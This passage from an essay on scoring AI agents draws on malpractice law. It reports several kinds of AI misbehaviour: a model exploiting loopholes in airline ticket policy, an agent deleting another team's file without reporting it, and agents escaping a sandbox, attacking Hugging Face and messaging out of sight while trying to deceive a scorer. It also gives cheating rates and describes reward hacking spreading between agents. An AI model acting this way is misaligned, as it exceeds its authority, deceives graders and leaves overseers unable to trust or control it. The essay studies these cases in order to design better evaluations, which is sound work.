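For example, suppose the customary treatment injures 10% of patients and a new one injures 6%. Doctors who follow custom never pay damages, while doctors who use the new treatment pay $500,000 after half of the injuries. The new treatment then costs them an average of 0.06 × 0.5 × $500,000, or $15,000 per patient. The safer treatment is more expensive for doctors because they get no credit for the injuries it prevents. An agreement score similarly penalizes an agent for improving on the reference policy.

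Some lawyers think existing law can solve the problem. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld pointed out in the journal Jotwell in 2015 that a custom applies only to the circumstances in which it developed. If a patient's condition differs significantly from the usual one, there is no customary way to treat it, and the doctor should be able to say so in court. Geistfeld adds that a patient could even sue a doctor for following a custom that didn't suit the case. This argument works well for unusual patients, but it doesn't help a doctor who has found a better treatment for ordinary ones.

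Peters thinks the reasonable-physician standard also protects innovators better, because they can defend a new treatment with scientific evidence even if few colleagues use it. This is plausible, but the doctor still has to convince peers or jurors that the treatment was competent.

Geistfeld was reviewing an article by Anna Laakmann, a legal scholar who proposed a larger change. American courts rarely second-guess company directors who made an informed decision in good faith, and Laakmann would give doctors similar protection. The doctor would have to consider the general evidence and customary practice, assess how well they fit the individual patient, and share all the important information with the patient. Doctor and patient would then decide together to depart from custom. Under this "medical judgment rule", courts would judge how the doctor reached the decision, regardless of whether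 it matched custom or how it turned out. Geistfeld notes that the rule depends on patients understanding enough to give meaningful consent.

In Britain, Lord Saatchi introduced the Medical Innovation Bill, under which a doctor would not have been negligent in departing from accepted treatments if the decision was "taken responsibly", according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Doctors would have had to meet several conditions, including consulting others.

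The Medical Protection Society's *Medical Innovation Bill* (2014) called the bill unnecessary because the law already allowed responsible doctors to innovate. This objection carries some weight because the society represents doctors and might have been expected to welcome more protection for them. The law firm Anthony Gold argued that the bill would have encouraged irresponsible experiments. Anthony Gold's *The Medical Innovation Bill* reports that the bill failed in the House of Commons.

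Much of this disagreement is about how often unusual treatments are improvements. The added legal risk for doctors who depart from custom deprives many patients of better treatment if most unusual treatments are good, but protects patients from overconfident doctors if most are bad. The cases that reach court can't settle this because they leave out the treatments that succeeded.

### Doctors move towards the custom that courts adopt

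Changes in American law provide some evidence that the choice of reference affects how doctors behave. Many states used to apply a "locality rule", which held doctors to the practices of other local doctors. States gradually replaced this rule with a national standard, so doctors in areas with unusual practices had a different reference to match.

In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, Frakes (2013) measured how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures before and after the change. The gap between a state's rate and the national rate shrank by 30–50%. For example, if a state's doctors had performed a procedure on 20% of eligible patients and the national rate was 30%, the ten-point gap would have narrowed to between five and seven points.

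Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found the same pattern in county surgery rates, with a stronger effect in rural counties. In related work, Frakes and Jena suggest that earlier studies found malpractice law had little effect on how doctors practise because those studies mostly looked at limits on damages, which change what a doctor pays for falling below the custom but not the custom itself.

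These results are good evidence that doctors respond to the standard courts apply, but it is less clear why. Frakes explains in an appendix to the 2013 article that the old rule also required patients to find a local doctor willing to testify against a colleague. Ending it may have made lawsuits easier to bring as well as changing the standard. The studies measure how far doctors moved towards the national rate, which supports one part of Parchomovsky and Stein's argument, that doctors adjust to the custom in force. They don't measure whether patients did better or whether innovation was lost because fewer doctors tried new treatments.

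### Following or rejecting an AI's advice

AI systems can now recommend a departure from custom. A doctor who receives such advice has two references and may have to go against either usual practice or the system's recommendation. This could happen often, since the AI and the physician differed in 43% of visits at the online clinic run with K Health.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how jurors might judge a doctor who accepts or rejects treatment advice from an AI system. About 2,000 American adults read a story in which the system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then judged the doctor's decision.

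When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar advantage. One explanation is that participants gave credit both for providing standard care and for following the advice. A doctor advised to give standard care can earn both by accepting, but one advised to give non-standard care can earn only one.

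This result differs from what a strict custom rule would produce, since under that rule standard care should protect the doctor whatever the software recommends. It suggests that jurors may accept an AI's recommendation as a reason to depart from custom. But the participants based their judgments on a short story, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors. The experiment also took place before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions may have changed since then, in either direction.

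### The careful and competent driver

The law of automated driving compares the vehicle with a hypothetical driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones.

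UN Regulation 157, an international rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, defines a similar driver numerically. When another car cuts in, its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on. The system is expected to prevent any collision that, according to the model, a competent driver could have prevented.

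The automated car doesn't have to brake when the model driver would. It can slow down earlier or more gently, as long as it avoids the collision. The rater feedback score for driving plans, by contrast, gives full marks only to a plan close to one that people have approved. But because the model driver sets only a minimum, a system gets no extra credit in that comparison for also avoiding collisions no human could prevent.

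Regulators also have to choose between judging each situation and judging the overall record. Suppose careful human drivers would have 100 collisions over a given distance and an automated system has 20, five of which a careful human would have avoided. A court hearing a claim about one of those five would focus on that collision, while a regulator deciding whether to allow the system should care more that it has 80 fewer collisions. Evaluators face the same choice when an agent beats its reference on average but makes some mistakes the reference would not.

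### Reasons and hindsight

An evaluator can borrow the third step of *Hunter v Hanley* by asking, when an agent departs from the reference, whether a competent agent with the same information might have done the same. If so, the evaluator shouldn't mark the departure as an error. As in the court cases, this test excuses a good departure but doesn't measure how much better it was, so ranking agents still requires comparing their results.

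The judge needs the agent's reasons to answer this question well, and the agent should record them before it acts, because a reason written afterwards can be an excuse. Even a reason written beforehand may not be what led to the action, but the evaluator can check whether the facts in it are true and whether the agent had already seen them. In the seat-change example, the agent might write that the swap tool never leaves the passenger without a seat, and the evaluator could check that claim against the tool's documentation.

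Courts also try to judge a decision by what was known when the defendant made it. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984), Lord Scarman said that an operation isn't negligent merely because later events show it was unnecessary. According to a summary of the case, it is enough that a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the decision as proper at the time.

An evaluator can apply this rule by showing the judge the trajectory only up to the disputed action. The judge then can't credit a lucky guess or blame the agent for a failure nobody could have foreseen. But the judge may also reject good departures that look wrong until they work, so the evaluator needs reruns to find those.

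The same rule protects the people who wrote the reference. The Toths' paediatrician was not negligent in ordering oxygen in 1953, although the treatment blinded a child. A doctor who ordered it the same way after the national study could not have relied on the practice of 1953. If an agent's departure shows that a reference procedure is wrong, the people who wrote it may have done nothing wrong, but the evaluator should stop using it to score later agents.

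## Telling an improvement from a loophole

An evaluator who stops counting every departure from the reference policy as an error has to decide which departures improve on it and which only look like improvements because the agent has found a gap in the rules. Anthropic has described its own model's conduct on one set of airline tasks in both ways.

### Changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes

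The tasks come from τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to flights on basic economy tickets, the cheapest kind, so the test counts refusal as the correct response.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes two ways in which the model avoided refusing:

- **Cancel and rebook.** The model cancelled the reservation and booked a new one for the dates the customer wanted. It reasoned that this did not count as a modification.
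- **Upgrade, then change.** The model moved the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy, and then changed the flights, which it allows for every other class. The customer could move back to the cheaper cabin afterwards.

The model repeatedly found such routes without being told to look for them, in several versions that Anthropic tested. It seems to have done so out of sympathy for the customers. When one customer needed to reschedule a trip because a relative had died, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

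The test marked these runs as failures. Anthropic then made a corrected version of the airline tasks that addresses the loopholes and other faults in the tasks and their grading.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 was level with Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks but about ten points ahead on the corrected ones. The seven-point gap between the two older models disappeared. Anthropic doesn't say how much of these changes came from fixing the loopholes and how much from the other corrections, so we can't tell from the table how much the loopholes alone lowered Opus 4.5's score.

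Anthropic's publications judge the behaviour differently. The company wrote in its guide to evaluations that the model had found a better solution for the user. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch announcement, called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" but added that clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is set up or graded instead of doing what its designers wanted.

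The system card also calls the model helpful, but describes a gap between following the letter of an instruction and following its spirit. It recommends that companies write policies precisely enough to close such gaps, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one way of reaching it. It advises against using τ2-bench's airline section to compare models or measure how well they follow policies.

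These descriptions are compatible, since a route can be good for the customer and still defeat the purpose of the rule. The system card is more useful to an evaluator because it reports an experiment. When Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model was working within the rules as it understood them and would not have overridden the airline. An agent that kept changing the flights after the clarification would be much more worrying. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers one policy and comes from a company testing its own model.

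### Whose interest defines "better"

The customer in the airline task is better off with the new flights if they are worth the extra cost. Whether the airline is better off depends on details the test doesn't specify.

Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $200 and an economy ticket costs $260. A customer who buys the cheaper ticket saves $60 by giving up the right to change flights. If the agent upgrades the ticket and then changes the flights, the customer pays that $60. If the agent then moves the customer back to basic economy and refunds the $60, the customer has changed a basic economy ticket without paying extra, and the rule against such changes has no practical effect.

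The airline could object even if the customer stays in the higher cabin. Suppose 100 customers would pay the $60 in advance in case their plans change, but only ten end up needing to change. The airline earns $6,000 if they all have to decide in advance and $600 if they can wait. But an airline that cares more about keeping its customers might be glad to sell a late upgrade to someone with a death in the family, and only the airline can say which it prefers.

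In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whom the model was supposed to be aligned to. He thought it had behaved well, provided nobody had told it to obey the spirit of the rules or maximise short-term profits. Human staff had done the same for him in the same situation. He thought an airline that dislikes the result should fix the rule. When he put the question to several models, Opus 4.5 found it difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline.

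This test was informal, but it shows that a panel of judges could easily split on the case. Anthropic advises that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a good task. The airline task doesn't meet that standard, because one expert may be judging for the customer and the other for the airline. Adding more experts won't resolve the disagreement until someone tells them whose interest counts.

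A practical way to tell an improvement from a loophole is to consider what the people responsible for the rule would do if they learned of the agent's method. They would add an improvement to the reference, but reword the rule to exclude a loophole. An evaluator can often ask them. This works less well when they have a stake in the answer. For example, an airline might want to prohibit a method that is fair to customers, while a regulator might take the customers' side.

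### Methods, safeguards and limits of authority

The steps in a reference procedure usually serve different purposes. Some are methods the author recommends because they work. Some guard against a danger that the agent may not be able to see. Others limit who may make a decision.

| Kind of step | Example from the seat change | What a better result without the step shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended method | Release the old seat, then assign the new one | The agent's method may be an improvement |
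| Safeguard | Send the passenger a code to confirm who they are | Very little, because the danger may not have arisen |
| Limit of authority | Ask a supervisor before waiving a fee | Nothing about whether the agent had permission |

An agent can improve on a recommended method by getting a better result. Using the tool that swaps seats in one call does this, because the only reason to release the old seat first was to move the passenger into the new one.

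Test results are a poor way to judge safeguards against rare events such as fraud. Suppose one seat request in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and each fraudulent change costs the airline $5,000. A confirmation code that stops these changes saves an average of $5 per request, so it is worth sending if it costs 50 cents in staff time and annoyance. But a test of 100 requests has about a 90% chance of including no impostors, in which case an agent that skips the code will look faster and cheaper, with no drawback. Rerunning the task from the step where the agent departed from the reference policy won't reveal the risk if the simulator doesn't include impostors.

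A safeguard can still be out of date or not worth the effort it takes. To find out, someone has to know what it protects against and how often that happens, and the agent's record of successes doesn't show either. The agent can point out that a step seems unnecessary, but the people who know what the step is for should decide whether to drop it.

A good result doesn't excuse an agent for exceeding its authority. The nurses in *Toth* gave more oxygen than the doctor had ordered, and they could not defend this by showing that other doctors would have ordered more. Similarly, an agent that waives a fee without asking a supervisor has broken the rule even if the supervisor would have agreed. The airline needs to know who is making these decisions, and it can't if agents act whenever they expect to be right.

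*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case of this kind. In a safety test, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check of the free space alone would have given it full marks.

The same article recounts a more serious incident from July 2026. OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Someone who judged the solution only by its inventiveness might have called it a remarkable improvement on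 the intended one.

The ban on changing basic economy tickets also limits the authority of the airline's agent, since it determines what the agent may offer. The case is hard because the same policy let the agent change the cabin, with the line "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". The policy permitted each call on its own, and the question is whether the airline had also permitted combining them.

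Evaluators can avoid some of these disputes by labelling each step as a recommended method, a safeguard or a limit when they write the reference. They can then check the outcome when an agent departs from a recommended method, and refer any departure from a safeguard or limit to whoever is responsible for it. If nobody remembers why a step is there, it makes sense to treat it as a safeguard wherever a mistake could do serious damage.

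### How the share of good departures changes a reviewer's results

Even a careful reviewer will accept some bad departures. How much this matters depends on how many of the departures were good.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 departures, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the real improvements and 10% of everything else. If 5% of the departures are improvements, the reviewer accepts 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 accepted departures, or about 30%, are real improvements. The same reviewer does much better when good departures are more common:

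| Improvements among 1,000 departures | Improvements accepted | Other departures accepted | Share of accepted departures that are improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 400 (40%) | 320 | 60 | 84% |

In general, if b is the share of departures that are improvements, h is the share of improvements the reviewer accepts and f is the share of other departures the reviewer accepts, then:

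share of accepted departures that are improvements = b·h / [b·h + (1 − b)·f]

With this reviewer, accepted departures are more likely than not to be improvements once b is above one in nine, or about 11%.

When improvements are rare, getting better at recognising them hardly helps. If the reviewer accepted all 50 improvements in the first row instead of 40, the share of accepted departures that are improvements would rise only from 30% to 34%. Rejecting more of the bad departures helps far more, but the reviewer would have to accept fewer than one in 100 bad departures to reach 84%.

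The sizes of the benefits and harms also matter. In the first row, accepting departures does more good than harm only if the average improvement's benefit is more than about 2.4 times the average bad departure's harm. In the last row, accepting them does more good than harm unless a bad departure's harm is more than about five times an improvement's benefit. A reviewer of seat changes might accept that risk, but a reviewer of drug doses might not.

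Departures are more likely to be improvements when the agent is more accurate, which is a reason to start out strict and relax as agents improve. In the earlier four-option model, the share of improvements among departures rose from 18% to 66% as the agent's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%. With the reviewer described here, the share among accepted departures would rise from 64% to 94%. But that model includes only honest mistakes. An agent that looks for loopholes produces bad departures that look good, so the reviewer will accept more than 10% of its bad departures.

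### How often agents cheat

Nobody seems to have measured what share of agents' departures from the reference policy are improvements. Researchers have measured how often agents cheat, which is part of the answer.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes one such measure for 20 models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs each model through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. These were some of the results in December 2026:

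| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table clearly isn't. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

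These rates should affect how an evaluator treats a surprising success. Suppose two agents each make a real improvement in 5% of their runs. In their other runs, the first cheats as often as GPT-6.2 Astra did and the second as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash did. If we ignore ordinary mistakes, and the reviewer accepts 80% of improvements and 10% of cheats, then 98% of the runs accepted from the first agent would be real improvements, compared with 39% from the second. This is only a rough guide, because agents may cheat more or less in daily use than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

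*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, agents must find hidden text by breaking into a simulated system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models the institute examined tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

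What counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. The Decoder's description of cheating includes shortcuts and workarounds as well as actions the rules explicitly prohibited. A real attacker would take a shortcut, so a test of how much damage a model could do might reasonably count it as a success. But if the test is meant to show that a model can carry out a particular kind of attack, a shortcut makes the result meaningless. One reason AISI gives for worrying about cheating is that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the task.

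### When doctors explain their departures

In one example from medicine, most of the departures under review were justified. Many hospitals score doctors by how often they follow quality measures, such as prescribing a recommended drug to patients with heart disease. Some patients have a good reason not to get the recommended care, but a simple score counts these cases as failures.

Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) summarises a study by Persell and colleagues of a system that reminded doctors about 16 quality measures for heart disease, heart failure, diabetes and prevention. A doctor who didn't follow a reminder could record a medical reason, and a panel of other doctors judged whether it was appropriate.

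Doctors recorded 650 exceptions in seven months. In 36, they gave no medical reason. The panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate and 3.1% inappropriate, and was uncertain about 3.3%. Even if we count the 36 as failures, the share of all exceptions judged appropriate is about 88%.

Sometimes the score was at fault. Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, a news report on the study, adds that in 78 cases the doctor recorded that the patient didn't have the condition that had triggered the reminder. Under an agreement score, the doctor would have lost points for not treating a disease the patient didn't have. Persell and colleagues thought the recorded reasons could make later reminders more accurate. They also warned that doctors who believe a measure is wrong may ignore it even when it is right.

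Reviewing every case took a lot of effort for a small benefit. Each case took less than five minutes, but the panel had to review 65 cases for every change in a patient's care. Inappropriate reasons were also much more common for diabetes (10.8%) than for preventive care (0.6%). Persell and colleagues suggested that hospitals could skip the review for measures where doctors rarely gave bad reasons. Evaluators of agents could do the same and spend their time on the tasks and models with the most cheating.

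The study doesn't show that patients did better because of the exceptions. The panel asked whether the doctor had a good reason, much as the court did in *Hunter v Hanley*, and didn't compare patients' outcomes. The sample also came from a single centre and included only departures that doctors chose to explain. Doctors who ignored a reminder and said nothing may have had worse reasons.

Global Family Doctor notes that the findings could differ if money were at stake, which is perhaps their most important limit. If a hospital paid doctors for every patient who either got the recommended care or had a recorded exception, recording an exception would often be the easiest way to get paid. The share of valid reasons would probably fall, even with the same doctors and the same panel.

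### Why excuses are riskier in training

An agent in training is much like a doctor who gets paid for exceptions, because each time the reviewer accepts a bad departure from the reference policy, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it.

Training also turns a reviewer's low error rate into a high one. Suppose an agent tries 20 kinds of bad departure equally often, and the reviewer always rejects 18 of them and always accepts the other two. The reviewer accepts 10% of bad departures, as in the earlier example. But training discourages the 18 kinds and encourages the other two. Eventually, nearly all of the agent's bad departures will be of those two kinds, and the reviewer will accept nearly all of them. If 40% of the agent's departures are still improvements, the share of real improvements among the accepted ones will fall from 84% to about 35%, even though the reviewer judges each kind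 of departure exactly as before.

Random errors would do less harm. If the reviewer accepted every kind of bad departure one time in ten, training would still favour improvements, which succeed eight times in ten and so would earn the agent much more. But reviewers' errors are seldom random, particularly when the reviewer is a language model that responds to the same features each time. Testing the reviewer before training can't show how well it will judge the departures that training selects.

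The effects may also spread beyond the original task. Faisal reports that, in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

Agents can pick up cheating from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

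Rejecting the cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating if they could still see it. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. So if a test saves its results where later agents can read them, excusing a bad departure can influence those agents much as a training reward would. Removing a suspected cheat from the record is safer than leaving it there with a warning.

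Evaluators can therefore be more generous in tests than in training. In a test, they can put surprising successes in a separate category until someone has examined them, and report the score with and without them. In training, they can leave such runs out, so the agent gets neither a reward nor a penalty for them. Like MONA, this gives up some good discoveries, but only until the evaluator has checked them. If the airline decides it is happy to sell late upgrades, its staff can add the route to the policy, and developers can then reward agents for using it.
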